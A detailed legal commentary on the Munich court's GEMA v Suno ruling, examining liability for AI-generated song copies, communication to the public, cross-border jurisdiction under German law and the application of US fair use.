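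The court found that Suno had this control (paragraph 400). Suno had chosen the songs as training data, trained the model on them and offered it to users, and it was responsible for the model's architecture and for the memorisation. GEMA's prompts contained no music, so the model determined the melody. A person who merely triggers the copying by entering a prompt is not the one who makes the copy. *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* (Thyagarajan) reported that the same chamber had already held in the OpenAI case that simple prompts do not shift liability to the user.

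The technical side of the copying cannot explain this result by itself, because an internet radio recorder also does all the technical work, yet the BGH treats its user as the maker of the recording. The Munich court distinguished the two cases (paragraph 401) on the ground that a recorder is only equipment for making a private copy, whereas Suno shaped the content of its model. A recorder saves the broadcast its user picks, but when a Suno user asks for a Schlager song with certain words, the model supplies Kristina Bach's melody. In practice, the result depended on who supplied the protected material. That is a sensible criterion for copyright, though it is quite different from the usual meaning of "control over the act" in criminal law.

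It also explains why GEMA's intentions made no difference. GEMA wanted to hear "Atemlos", but that did not put the melody into the prompt. The repetition is a slightly better argument for Suno, because a person who enters a prompt 176 times and picks the best result does influence which song is kept. But the generator had already made each copy before anyone could listen and choose.

### Lyrics, melodies and uploads

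The rule is easy to apply to GEMA's prompts and harder to apply to others.

| What the user enters | Source of the melody | Who makes the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics, a title and a genre | The model | Suno (decided) |
| A description of the melody, note by note | The prompt | Probably the user (not decided) |
| A recording of the song | The upload | Probably the user (not decided) |

The court said only that control "could" pass to a user who provokes an output by repeatedly changing the prompt to steer the result. It did not discuss uploaded sample recordings, which Suno's generator accepts, or prompts that spell out a tune.

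If a user dictates every note of the "Atemlos" chorus, even a model that had never been trained on the song could produce the melody. Suno's choice of training data would then have nothing to do with the infringement, so the court's main reason for holding Suno responsible would not apply. But if a user enters only the first five notes and the model adds the other 45 from memorized training data, most of the protected melody comes from Suno. The judgment sets no threshold for such mixed cases.

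Uploading a recording resembles using the radio recorder, since the user supplies the whole song. But the generator returns a new version, perhaps with another voice and arrangement, and Suno chose to offer that function. A court could reasonably decide that both Suno and the user had a part in the copying. Even if the user were the only perpetrator, Suno could still be liable, because the BGH's rules also cover people who assist someone else's infringement.

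GEMA helped its case on responsibility by suing only over the music. Its staff had typed in the lyrics, so in a suit over those, Suno could have argued much more convincingly that the user had supplied the protected material.

Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, lists as one of the ruling's key points that the provider, not the user, is liable. Stated as a general rule, this goes further than the court did. Morrison Foerster more precisely limits its summary to works that a model reproduces in response to relatively simple prompts. Reed Smith also notes that no appeal court has yet tested the legal basis that the OpenAI and Suno rulings share.

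### Why GEMA lost on making available

Authors also have the exclusive right to communicate their works to the public without handing over copies. Section 15(2) UrhG names several forms of this, including broadcasting and making works available online, but the list is not exhaustive. German courts recognise an "unnamed" form of communication to the public where Article 3(1) of the InfoSoc Directive gives authors broader rights than the named forms do (paragraph 370). GEMA relied on this unnamed form as its fallback argument.

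Making a work available under section 19a means letting people reach it at a place and time of their choice. A subscriber to a streaming service, for example, can play "Atemlos" at midnight. The court held that GEMA had not proved that Suno's users could do the same (paragraph 316). A user who may need 176 identical prompts to get the song cannot get it at a time of their choosing. GEMA's additional examples did not help because they were of songs outside the suit.

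A free Suno account allows ten songs a day, and each prompt produces two. If both count towards the limit, entering the 176 prompts for "Atemlos" takes 36 days, while the four for "Mambo No. 5" can be entered in one day. A person who can get a song within a day is much closer to having it on demand. The court's reason is therefore convincing for "Atemlos" and weak for "Mambo No. 5", but the court rejected the claim for all six songs together.

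### The act of communication

GEMA won on the unnamed form of communication to the public. For a direct communication, the court required an act of communication and a public (paragraph 371). EU law defines the act broadly, whatever technology is used. The court found that Suno had performed it by giving users online access to a model that contains the songs (paragraphs 375 to 377). This applies even if nobody retrieves a song, just as a website that offers a pirated film infringes copyright before anyone watches it.

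This is hard to reconcile with the court's decision on section 19a. The judges held that Suno kept the songs ready for users to call up, just after holding that users could not call them up when they wanted. They also took the rule that an offer is enough from the provision on making works available online in Article 8 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which covers the form of communication they had rejected.

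The two findings can be reconciled if the unnamed form of communication covers access that is open to everyone but uncertain in its result. This reading is defensible, since Article 3(1) covers "any communication to the public" and mentions making available only as one form. But the court did not say how small the chance of getting a song can be before the provider is no longer offering it. To set such a limit, an appeal court would need to know how often users' attempts succeed, which nobody established at trial.

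The claim over the outputs does not have this difficulty, because the generator delivers a recording containing the song. The court attributed the delivery to Suno for much the same reasons as the copying (paragraph 390). It cited a 2025 article by Baumann, Nordemann and Pukas, who also attribute the content of outputs to the provider.

### Whether Suno played a central role

Suno objected that it had no "central role" in any communication. The CJEU uses this criterion in cases about people who help others share works, such as the operators of The Pirate Bay, who indexed files that users exchanged. Suno said its generator was meant to create new music, that it had done nothing to promote infringement, and that GEMA had played the central role by searching for the originals.

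The court replied that the criterion applies only to indirect communication. Suno had opened access to the content of its own model, so it was not comparable to a hosting platform or an equipment supplier (paragraphs 379 and 380). Because Suno argued that the criterion always applies, the judges considered it anyway and found that Suno met it. Users could obtain the songs with simple prompts only because Suno had trained a model that memorised them. This is a good answer to the point about GEMA's searches, because those searches would have found nothing in a model without the songs.

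The CJEU also considers whether the provider acted deliberately and in full knowledge of the consequences. Suno denied that it had known of any memorisation. The court did not require Suno to know which songs its model had memorised, and based its finding of knowledge on several pieces of evidence (paragraph 382):

- A 2021 study by Carlini and colleagues had shown that people could extract training data from neural networks.
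- YouTube tutorials explained step by step how to make cover versions of famous songs with Suno.
- Suno had deliberately circumvented the rolling cipher to get its training data.

The tutorials are the strongest of this evidence because they concern Suno's own product, although a cover made from famous lyrics can have a new tune. The 2021 study was about language models and shows only a general risk. The circumvention shows how Suno obtained the songs, but not what it expected the model to do with them. Together, the evidence better supports a finding that Suno should have expected some matches than a finding that it knew of them. The weak evidence of knowledge matters only if a higher court decides that Suno's communication was indirect.

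The court also took into account that Suno acts for profit, which counts towards communication to the public but is not essential to it.

### A large enough public

In the CJEU's case law, a public is an indefinite and fairly large number of potential recipients. It includes people who can access the same work one after another as well as those who can access it at the same time. Anyone with an internet connection can register with Suno for free, so the court readily found that the offer of the model reached a public (paragraph 386).

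Suno objected that the same prompt does not reliably give two people the same result, so GEMA had not shown that many people could get any of the songs in identical form. The court did not require identical outputs. Its reasoning is sound because GEMA's claim concerns the composition. Two users may receive "Atemlos" in different voices and at different speeds, but both hear Kristina Bach's melody. The differences would have mattered much more if GEMA had claimed rights in a particular recording.

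Suno also objected that outputs are private. Unless the user publishes a song, other people can open it only with its direct web address. Suno accepted that songs might reach a public through its streaming service, where users share their music, but GEMA had not sued over that service.

Suno's generator had about 2.2 million visitors in October 2024, and the court thought this was enough for a public even if only every 4th or every 176th prompt produced a match (paragraph 394). But not every visitor asks for "Atemlos". Suppose one visitor in a thousand entered its lyrics once. About 13 people would have received the song that month if one prompt in 176 produced a match, and about 550 if one in four did. The CJEU excludes groups that are too small, so the success rate could decide the outcome for a rare output if courts counted only actual recipients.

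The court counted potential recipients, which is the correct test for an offer but less obviously right for the six outputs in evidence. It did not find that anyone outside the litigation had received those recordings, and it relied on the same pool of registered users as it had for the offer of the model. A comparison with streaming supports the court's approach, since a streaming service is not private just because each stream goes to one listener. The comparison works if Suno's generator delivers the same songs to many users over time, but GEMA's evidence on that was thin. The finding of a public is therefore more secure for the offer of the model than for the individual outputs.

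### A new public

The songs were already on YouTube, where anyone could hear them. A further communication of a work infringes copyright only if it uses a different technical process or reaches a new public, meaning people the rightholder did not have in mind when authorising the original communication.

The court relied on the "new public" criterion (paragraphs 387 and 388). Under BGH case law, a rightholder who allows a work on one website has only that site's visitors in mind, not everyone on the internet. Posting the work on another site without consent therefore reaches a new public. The court considered this even clearer for a model. A composer who permits a song on YouTube can expect a share of what YouTube pays for it and can have it taken down, but can do neither for a version that Suno generates.

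GEMA had also argued that turning the songs into parameters was a different technical process. The court did not need this argument, which would have raised the question of whether training is itself part of the communication.

### The hosting exemption

Suno also relied on Article 6 of the EU Digital Services Act, which protects hosting services from liability for information their users provide. For instance, a video platform is generally not liable for an illegal upload it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. Suno described itself as a platform for content generated by its users.

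The court rejected the defence because the exemption does not cover a provider's own content (paragraphs 409 and 410). The CJEU distinguishes between neutral providers, which store information passively, and active ones, which can know or control what they store. Suno's model had produced the songs, and GEMA's prompts had not determined their music, so the outputs were Suno's own information. GEMA had also argued that Article 6 does not apply to injunctions, but the court did not decide this point.

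This defence depends on the same facts as Suno's argument about who made the copies. If a user uploads a recording of "Daddy Cool", the file is information provided by a user, and Suno has a better claim to be its host. That claim would not necessarily extend to the new version the generator makes from it. The exemption could also be relevant to songs that users publish on Suno's streaming service, but the court did not have to consider them.

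### Temporary copies

Section 44a UrhG permits certain fleeting copies that computers make as part of a technical process. Without it, viewing a web page could infringe copyright, because the browser has to copy the page into memory. The exception applies only if the copy has no economic significance of its own and is made to enable either a transmission between third parties or a lawful use of the work.

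Suno said that its German edge servers automatically delete each output within a few minutes and that it keeps the permanent copies in the United States. If so, the temporary copies were the only copies of the outputs that Suno's service made in Germany, and the exception could have defeated GEMA's reproduction claim over the outputs. GEMA disputed that the copies were temporary. The court did not decide whether they were, because it found that they failed the exception's other conditions (paragraphs 404 to 406).

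The court held that the copies had economic significance of their own because they let users listen to a song before the generator has finished it. Suno had said that users expect such quick access, and the court reasoned that meeting this expectation helps Suno keep customers and increase its profits. This argument is too broad, since almost every temporary copy on the internet makes some commercial service faster, and the exception would cover little if that were enough to rule a copy out.

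The court's other reason is better. The copies did not serve a transmission between third parties, since Suno generated the songs itself, and they did not serve a lawful use, since the outputs infringed the right of communication to the public. The judges added that Suno had obtained its training songs by circumventing the rolling cipher, but this is less relevant, because how Suno obtained them does not determine whether a user may lawfully listen to an output.

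### Filters, takedowns and terms of use

Suno told the court that a filter reliably prevented users from entering protected lyrics word for word, and that it restricted artists' names, producers' tags and audio uploads. It also said that third parties could report outputs for removal, and that its terms of use prohibited users from entering protected material or generating songs that might infringe other people's rights.

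According to GEMA, these safeguards were not yet in place when it sued in January 2025. No filter had stopped its staff from entering the complete lyrics of six hits. In February 2025 a Reddit user was surprised to now get an error message for original lyrics, which suggests that Suno introduced or tightened the filter at about that time. The court did not establish the date. It cited the Reddit post as evidence that entering famous lyrics was a known practice.

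The court gave Suno's precautions no weight when deciding who was responsible for the outputs and whether they reached a public. It called a breach of the terms of use irrelevant to memorisation (paragraph 257), and it rejected a fair use argument based on the safeguards because infringing outputs had occurred anyway. This is right for past infringements, because a later filter cannot undo them and a contract between Suno and its users cannot take away the rights of composers who never signed it.

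The safeguards could become more important on appeal. In its 2021 ruling on YouTube and the file-hosting service Cyando, the CJEU treated a platform's failure to take appropriate technical measures as a sign that it was communicating works deliberately. Advocate General Szpunar also considers adequate measures relevant to a chatbot provider's responsibility. The Munich judges discussed Suno's knowledge in case its communication was only indirect. They cited the YouTube ruling there but did not examine the filter. A higher court that regarded Suno's role as indirect would have to find out when the filter began to work and how well it worked.

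A filter that only compares words can miss outputs that closely match existing songs. *Bob's Confetti* got such matches from Suno's model without using the original lyrics. It used nonsense texts that imitated their sounds, rhymes and cadence, as LG München I explains at paragraph 244. To catch such outputs, Suno would have to compare the finished melody with existing songs.

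## Jurisdiction: why a Munich court ruled on training in the United States

Suno objected to the German court's jurisdiction over GEMA's training claim because it had made every training copy in the United States. The court overruled the objection, and its order forbids Suno to copy the six songs in the United States to train a music generator. Suno did not dispute the court's jurisdiction over GEMA's claims about the songs in the model, the offer of the model and the outputs, because these concerned acts in Germany.

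### Three questions in a cross-border case

A dispute that crosses a border raises three separate questions: which court may hear it, which country's law that court applies, and where the winner can enforce the judgment. Suppose a driver from Vienna injures a tourist from Munich in Vienna. EU rules let the tourist sue the driver's insurer in Munich. The Munich court will apply Austrian law, and if the insurer refuses to pay, the tourist will probably have to enforce the judgment in Austria.

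The Munich court ruled on Suno's training copies under US copyright law, and enforcing its order in the United States would depend on American courts. Some summaries confuse the court's jurisdiction with the law it applied. The law firm Bristows (2026), for example, describes the ruling as the first in Europe to hold that training outside the EU can cause German copyright liability, but Suno's liability for training arises under US law.

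### Why two countries' laws applied

Because copyright is territorial, Kristina Bach has separate German and American copyrights in "Atemlos", and copying in the United States can infringe only the American one. The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which country's law applies to most claims that do not arise from a contract. In line with the territorial principle, Article 8(1) requires a court to apply the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. That country can be outside the EU (paragraph 421).

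US law did not govern everything in the training claim, however.

| Matter | Law applied | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Storage in the model, offer and outputs | German copyright law | GEMA sought protection for Germany (paragraph 178) |
| Copying for training | US copyright law | GEMA sought protection for the United States (paragraphs 420 and 421) |
| Whether the writers had validly given GEMA their rights | German contract law | GEMA, based in Germany, performs the main service under these contracts (paragraph 423) |
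| Whether the alleged facts were true | German rules of evidence | A court weighs evidence by its own country's rules (paragraph 424) |

GEMA still faced the American fair use defence in Munich, but suing there helped it prove the facts. The judges found memorisation under German rules and relied on that finding for the US claim too. In an American court, GEMA would have had to prove its case again under American procedure.

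Combining two legal systems also left a gap, because claimants in the United States obtain the other side's documents through pre-trial discovery, which German courts do not have. According to SKW Schwarz, the court filled the gap by applying section 242 of the German Civil Code, the general duty of good faith, by analogy. GEMA could therefore demand information about the American copying as well.

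The choice of US law has caused little controversy. *AI Training & Copyright Part 3* (2026), a detailed critique of the judgment by the law firm Freshfields, accepts that choice as a consistent application of the principle that copyright is territorial. The dispute is over whether the Munich court should have heard the US claim.

### From Munich to the United States

No treaty determines whether a German court can rule on training in the United States. Countries disagreed widely about jurisdiction over intellectual property when the Hague Conference, which drafts treaties on cross-border law, took up the subject, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims*. The EU's regulation on jurisdiction does not settle the question either, because Suno is not domiciled in the EU.

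Germany has no separate code on jurisdiction over defendants from outside the EU, so its courts use the venue rules, which determine which local court hears a case. If a venue rule gives a German court local jurisdiction, the court infers that it has international jurisdiction too. German lawyers call this dual function *Doppelfunktionalität*. For example, section 32 of the Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO) lets the victim of a wrongful act sue where it took place. If that was in Munich, the court there has both local and international jurisdiction. The Munich judges noted that the principle also applies outside the ZPO, since the BGH had applied it to a venue rule in the Insurance Contracts Act (paragraph 115).

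Section 131(1) of the Collecting Societies Act (VGG) sets a separate venue rule for collecting societies, which must sue over an infringement either where it took place or where the infringer has its seat. Suno offered its generator throughout Germany, including in Munich, so the court had jurisdiction over the German acts (paragraph 116).

If different courts have jurisdiction under the first paragraph over several disputes with the same infringer, the concentration rule in the second paragraph lets the society bring all its claims before one of them. For example, if a concert promoter plays GEMA's repertoire without a licence in Munich and then in Hamburg, GEMA can sue over both concerts in Munich. The court applied the same rule to Suno, with the United States in place of Hamburg (paragraphs 118 to 123).

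Suno objected that the concentration rule only distributes cases among German courts, so it can apply only if Germany already has international jurisdiction over each claim. The court answered that the rule, like any other venue rule, also determines international jurisdiction, and that its wording does not require every infringement to have taken place in Germany. If none had, German courts would have no jurisdiction at all (paragraph 123).

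This answer does not address a difficulty in the wording. The second paragraph applies when different courts have jurisdiction *under the first*. For the training copies, the first paragraph points to the place of copying and to Suno's seat, both in the United States. But a German statute cannot give an American court jurisdiction. The rule therefore applies here only if judges treat the American court as if German law had given it jurisdiction. The text allows that reading, but it is not the natural one.

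Tobias Lutzi, who writes on private international law, discussed this route in *Muscles from Munich* the day after the hearing. He wondered whether the condition of "different courts" could be met, since Suno might have trained its model in only one place. He suggested that infringements of another kind, such as streaming outputs in Germany, could supply the second court. The Munich judges took this view, holding that the infringements can differ in kind as long as the infringer is the same (paragraph 120).

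### A rule for travelling promoters

The concentration rule dates from the 1960s, when courts in Berlin let collecting societies sue over unlicensed performances at their own seat, wherever in Germany the music had been played. A dance-hall owner on the other side of the country therefore had to defend himself in Berlin. To end this practice, the legislature moved such cases to the place of the infringement (paragraph 125).

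That created a new problem for the societies, because a promoter who moved "from place to place" could force them to sue in one town after another. The legislature added the concentration rule to prevent this, and used the example of the moving promoter to explain the rule in a memorandum of March 1962. The rule survived with only editorial changes when the VGG replaced the older statute in 2016.

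Suno argued that this history limits the rule to infringements within Germany. The court replied that the legislature had deliberately worded the rule abstractly, and it cited a 1969 BGH decision about a festival tent business to show that the rule does not apply only to travelling promoters (paragraph 126). This answers only part of the objection, because a rule can cover many kinds of infringer and still apply only inside Germany. Nothing in the court's account of the memorandum suggests that anyone in 1962 was thinking of acts abroad.

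Suno can also use this history to argue that suing it in Munich is unfair. The reform was mainly meant to stop collecting societies from bringing distant defendants to their home court. GEMA brought an American company to Munich, which the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026) calls GEMA's "home territory", over copies made in America. The court can reply that Suno had to defend itself there anyway over its German acts, as the promoter with concerts in Munich and Hamburg would. That reduces the burden on Suno, though the US claim added foreign law to the case.

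### Why collecting societies have this privilege

The judges justified their reading mainly by pointing to the special position of collecting societies (paragraph 127). German law regulates these societies closely; for instance, they must grant licences on appropriate terms and cannot simply refuse a user. Because only collecting societies can use section 131, the court saw no danger that German courts would claim excessive jurisdiction.

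The court cited Lutzi for this argument, but he was more doubtful than the citation suggests. In *Muscles from Munich* he wrote that the provision is clearly meant to allocate cases within Germany, and that an international reading would create a "clearly exorbitant" forum for the claimant. He added only that the regulation of collecting societies *might* justify it. The duty to license explains why a society should be able to pursue infringers efficiently, but it explains less well why a company should be sued in Germany over what it did elsewhere.

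The court also relied on efficiency (paragraph 128), much as it had when it allowed GEMA to add the training claim. The German and American claims overlap a good deal, but the court's interpretation does not require this. It allows a society to combine infringements that are different and independent of each other (paragraph 126). On that reading, if an American festival company played one song in Munich without a licence, GEMA could sue it there over every festival in Texas that had used songs for which GEMA held the US rights.

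### International law and the link to Germany

Suno argued that international law does not allow such a broad reading. The court distinguished between a state's powers to make rules, decide cases and enforce judgments (paragraph 129). Only enforcement is strictly territorial, so a German bailiff may not seize servers in Massachusetts without American consent. To make rules or decide cases, a state needs only a genuine link to the matter. That link can be an effect on its territory, harm to its citizens or a threat to its important legal interests.

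The court chose the last of these, known as the protective principle, because section 131 helps collecting societies enforce rights on behalf of many people (paragraph 130). This is an odd choice, because states usually invoke the protective principle against threats to the state itself, such as counterfeiting. The effects of the training would have been a better link to Germany, since Suno used the copies made in America to build the model it then offered in Germany.

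Suno also argued that the court's reading violated the principle that the law of the protecting country applies. The judges rightly rejected this, because that principle determines which law applies, not which court has jurisdiction (paragraph 131).

The judges' reply to another objection is less accurate. Suno argued that courts must interpret narrowly any exception to the rule that defendants are sued in their home courts. The judges answered that the decisions Suno had cited establish no such principle (paragraph 132). One of these was Kalfelis, a 1988 ruling in which the CJEU said, in the passage the judges cite, that such exceptions must be interpreted restrictively. The judges were right that Kalfelis concerned a different question, whether a court with jurisdiction over a wrongful act could also decide claims of another kind. The CJEU was also interpreting a European convention whose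 rules on such exceptions did not cover American defendants. The principle therefore exists, but it does not bind a German court that applies section 131 to Suno.

Suno had also cited a 1965 BGH decision to show that a defendant has a special interest in litigating at home. The judges said the BGH had decided only that a party can appeal on the ground that a court wrongly assumed international jurisdiction (paragraph 133). If so, Suno could rely on the decision to contest jurisdiction on appeal.

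As a fallback, the court held that even if section 131 required a sufficient link to Germany, this case had one, because GEMA has its seat there, most of the writers are German, and the German and American infringements are closely connected (paragraph 134). Freshfields find this hardly convincing. They object that a claimant's seat is generally irrelevant to international jurisdiction, and that the writers' nationality cannot matter when the rights in question are American. They also point out that the court did not treat the German and non-German writers differently.

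These criticisms weaken the first two links but not the third. Freshfields describe the American acts as completely separate infringements, but this overstates the separation, because the training produced the same model that Suno stored on German servers. An appeal court could keep the result and narrow the rule by requiring this close connection. The narrower rule would still allow GEMA's claim but exclude one over festivals in Texas.

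### Criticism from abroad

*Throwing comity to the wind, German court rules that U.S. company Suno* (2026), a post on the US blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, objected on the day of the ruling that countries do not typically judge conduct outside their borders. Its author did not yet have the judgment. Comity is the restraint that courts show towards matters that belong to another country. As an example of the usual caution, the post cited the EU's own brief in Abitron v Hetronic, an American trademark case.

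The comparison is imperfect because in Abitron, American courts had applied American trademark law to sales in Europe, whereas the Munich court applied American law to copying in America. European courts have also considered claims under US copyright law before. In Lucasfilm v Ainsworth (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed English courts to decide whether a maker of Stormtrooper helmets had infringed US copyright. But the Munich ruling is more unusual because the helmet maker lived in England, where he was sued, while Suno was not sued at home.

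Guadamuz thought German courts clearly had jurisdiction over the outputs, but he was less willing to accept that they could forbid an American company to do something in America that may be fair use there. In his post on the ruling, he doubted that this part would stand, though he said he still had to work through the question in detail. He was also concerned that a German court had decided the point for an American company while American courts were still working out how fair use applies to AI training.

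A post on Transnational Litigation Blog also calls the outcome surprising, since a court with jurisdiction based on the place of a wrongful act can normally rule only on infringements in its own country. The post attributes the exception to a German policy of protecting authors, and compares it with a French rule that gives French courts jurisdiction over certain claims about music in films. But it wrongly says that section 131 allows a suit at the collecting society's seat, a practice the legislature ended in the 1960s. The explanation is also incomplete, because individual authors, who need protection most, cannot use section 131.

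### Who can use this route

Only a collecting society can bring a US claim to Germany under section 131. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that music publishers and record labels cannot. If Kristina Bach had sued Suno herself, she could have relied on section 32 ZPO for the outputs in Germany, but not for the training in America. She could still benefit from section 131 because she had given GEMA the necessary rights.

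GEMA argued in the alternative that the court had jurisdiction under section 23 ZPO, which allows a suit against a foreign defendant that has property in Germany. This route might be open to more claimants, though the BGH also requires a sufficient link to Germany. Suno replied that section 131 is exclusive and displaces section 23, and the court did not have to decide the point. Lutzi mentions a counter-argument from other contexts, that a venue rule can be exclusive within Germany without being exclusive internationally. If an appeal court rejected the reading of section 131, GEMA might still establish jurisdiction under section 23, provided that Suno has property in Germany.

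A collecting society also needs a claim of infringement in Germany to which it can attach the foreign claim. A coherent allegation is enough to establish jurisdiction (paragraph 116), so GEMA could lose its German claims on appeal and the Munich court would still have jurisdiction over the American one. But if a company trained its model abroad and never offered it in Germany, GEMA would have no German claim to attach the foreign one to.

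## Fair use: a German court applies US copyright law

Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. Suno relied on it against GEMA's claim over the training copies, the only claim that the Munich court (LG München I) decided under US law. The court rejected the defence and found that all four statutory factors favoured the composers (paragraphs 447 to 531).

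### The four factors

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act gives examples of uses that can be fair, such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. It then lists four factors that a court must consider:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is;
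4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

Courts weigh the factors together, so a defendant can lose on one and still win the case. A critic who quotes two lines of "Atemlos" in a review is using a creative work, which counts against her. But she quotes little, uses it for a different purpose, and her review does not replace the song.

German judges must establish foreign law themselves, including how foreign courts apply it. Suno wanted an expert on US law, but the judges refused (paragraph 426). They relied on the statute, the US rulings the parties submitted and the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich.

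The court readily found that Suno had made copies. Downloading, converting and backing up the songs all counted as copying, even if nobody ever listened to the results (paragraphs 443 and 444). The judges did not decide whether the model's parameters are also a copy under US law, because GEMA's US claim did not cover that (paragraph 445). Memorisation still mattered to the US claim, because it linked the training copies to the outputs.

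### Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta

Suno relied mainly on two June 2025 rulings by federal trial judges in northern California. In each case, authors had sued a developer for training language models on their books.

In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use. He also allowed the company to scan printed books it had bought, because the scans replaced the paper copies and stayed inside the company. But he held that Anthropic had infringed copyright by downloading pirated books to build a permanent library. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called the ruling a "somewhat nuanced path". The parties later settled the dispute over the pirated books, and the US court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026.

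In Kadrey v Meta, the judge also ruled for the developer, but reluctantly. Meta had taken books from a shadow library, a website of pirated copies. The judge thought that training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because generative AI could flood the market and weaken the incentive to write. He ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had given him no evidence that this was happening to their books.

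The Munich judges distinguished both cases from Suno's by what the models had output (paragraph 480). The plaintiffs in Bartz had not alleged that Anthropic's model produced infringing text, and Alsup wrote that they would have "a different case" if it had. In Kadrey, even prompts designed to extract training data produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from a book. Suno's generator had returned recognisable versions of whole songs.

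The distinction is sound because both American judges relied on the absence of such outputs. It means Suno cannot rely on its best precedents, but it does not prove that Suno would have lost before the same judges. Alsup said that infringing outputs would make a different case, but he did not say how he would decide it.

### Purpose and character of the use

The leading authority on the first factor is the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in Andy Warhol Foundation v Goldsmith. Warhol had made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed it to a magazine. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because the portrait and her photograph were both used to illustrate magazine articles about Prince. If a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original, this factor will probably count against it unless the user has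 another justification. A use is called transformative if it has a further purpose or different character, which is a matter of degree.

GEMA argued that Suno's model had created nothing new and only generated copies. Suno replied that both Californian judges had considered AI training highly transformative. It said it had wanted only information about musical style and structure, and that copyright does not protect style.

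The court agreed that training a music generator can be transformative in general (paragraph 484). But it held that the use of these six songs was not, because the outputs were substantially similar music that people could listen to in the same way as the originals. Suno's plan to build a new kind of software did not change this, since the court looked at the objective purpose of the use. The judges also rejected a comparison with search engines. US courts have allowed search engines to display small versions of pictures because these direct people to the websites with the originals, whereas a generated "Atemlos" does not direct anyone to Kristina Bach's song.

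To reach this result, the judges had to find that the outputs would also infringe copyright under US law. The American test is whether the new work contains protected elements of the original and whether an ordinary listener would find the two substantially similar. The judges considered this equivalent to the German test of recognisability and adopted their earlier findings (paragraph 489). In an American trial, a jury would normally decide what an ordinary listener would find, and it might disagree with the judges about the looser matches, "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin".

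Suno also argued that the outputs could not infringe because GEMA itself had requested them. The court answered that GEMA's US claim was directed only at the training copies and that the outputs were evidence of what those copies had led to (paragraph 502). That answers the objection, but if the outputs are only evidence, the court has to judge the purpose of the training, and GEMA's selected outputs are weak evidence of that. Suno had similarly argued that infringing outputs were isolated at most. The judges replied that these infringements were serious and central to the dispute (paragraph 482).

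American lawyers disagree about how much such outputs should count. Law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge how transformative a use is by the outputs produced under realistic conditions. He wrote the brief for the New York copyright cases against OpenAI, but the argument applies equally to Suno. By that standard, GEMA's evidence is again stronger for "Mambo No. 5" than for "Atemlos".

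In the same litigation, Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightholders, denies that AI training has any transformative purpose. The Munich court took a position between these two, accepting that training can be transformative, but not for a song that the model reproduces.

### The source of the songs and the rolling cipher

The court thought the similar purpose and Suno's commercial aims were enough to decide the first factor. It added that how Suno had obtained the songs also counted heavily against the company (paragraphs 504 to 510).

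The two Californian judges disagreed on this point. Alsup wrote that a company infringes copyright if it downloads pirated books it could have bought, even if it immediately uses them for a transformative purpose. The judge in Kadrey thought that an unlawful source does not automatically rule out fair use, and he doubted that a defendant's bad faith matters much. The Munich judges took a middle position, that an unlawful source weighs against fair use but does not rule it out.

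The Munich judges relied on Harper & Row v Nation Enterprises (1985), in which the Supreme Court counted it against a magazine that it had used a stolen manuscript of former President Gerald Ford's memoirs. The judges thought this settled whether bad faith weighs against fair use. They cited Google v Oracle (2021) on other points, but did not mention that the Supreme Court there called scepticism about the role of bad faith "justifiable". Their view of bad faith is therefore defensible but less secure than they suggest.

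The Munich judges also overstated Bartz. They say at paragraph 504 that Alsup could not treat training on the pirated books as transformative because of the books' source, but they say at paragraph 468 that he did not have to decide that question.

The New York dispute involves the same question. Sag would consider an unlawful source under the fourth factor, as a possible market harm, while Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

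Whether Suno's source was unlawful depends on section 1201 of the same title of the US Code. It prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. For measures that only prevent copying, it bans the trade in circumvention tools but not the act of circumvention. Suno therefore argued that YouTube's rolling cipher only stops people from copying songs by downloading them. Anyone can listen to "Atemlos" on YouTube, so in Suno's view the cipher does not restrict access to the song.

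The court held that the cipher controls access (paragraph 510). Three US trial courts had already held this in UMG Recordings v Kurbanov (2021), Yout v Recording Industry Association of America (2022) and Cordova v Huneault (2026). The judges added that one measure can control both access and copying, and they rejected Suno's argument about effectiveness, as they had under German law.

The best argument for this view is that the public can reach only the stream, while Suno gained access to the stored file. Suno can reply that section 1201 protects access to a *work*, and that the song is the same work in a stream and in a file. If every barrier to downloading were an access control, the statute's distinction would almost disappear. The Munich court followed the available case law, but an American appeal court could take Suno's objection seriously.

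The judges were inconsistent about what Suno knew. Suno said it had made an honest mistake about the law. The court left open whether this was true at paragraph 510, but in its decision on the injunction, at paragraph 544, it said that Suno *knowingly* violated section 1201. An appeal court would have to resolve this inconsistency if it gave Suno's bad faith any weight. The finding on section 1201 affected only fair use and the injunction, as the court's order contains no separate ban on circumvention.

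### The nature of the songs and the amount copied

The second factor was the easiest for GEMA. US law protects creative works more strongly than factual ones because the public has a greater need for facts. Suno pointed out that the songs had already been published. The court replied that publication status matters mainly when a work is unpublished, since copying such a work is hardly ever fair (paragraph 513).

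Suno also compared its training with Google Books, whose book search US judges had accepted as fair use. But the judge in Kadrey had rejected that comparison for language models, because they learn from the way authors express themselves. He wrote that even the statistical relationships between words are a product of creative expression. The same is true of the relationships between notes in a melody. However, this factor seldom decides a case, and Anthropic and Meta both won on fair use for training despite losing on it.

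The third factor is how much of the work the defendant copied, and Suno had copied each song in full. US courts sometimes allow this if the new purpose requires it and the public does not get the copy. In Sega v Accolade (1992), a game maker copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Google copied whole books for its book search but showed readers only snippets, each about an eighth of a page long.

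GEMA said Suno had gone beyond analysis because the songs reached the public in the outputs. Suno said the amount it copied was appropriate to its purpose. The court agreed with GEMA (paragraph 515). It added that the purpose of copying in cases such as Sega was to reach unprotected elements of a program, whereas Suno's model also took the protected music.

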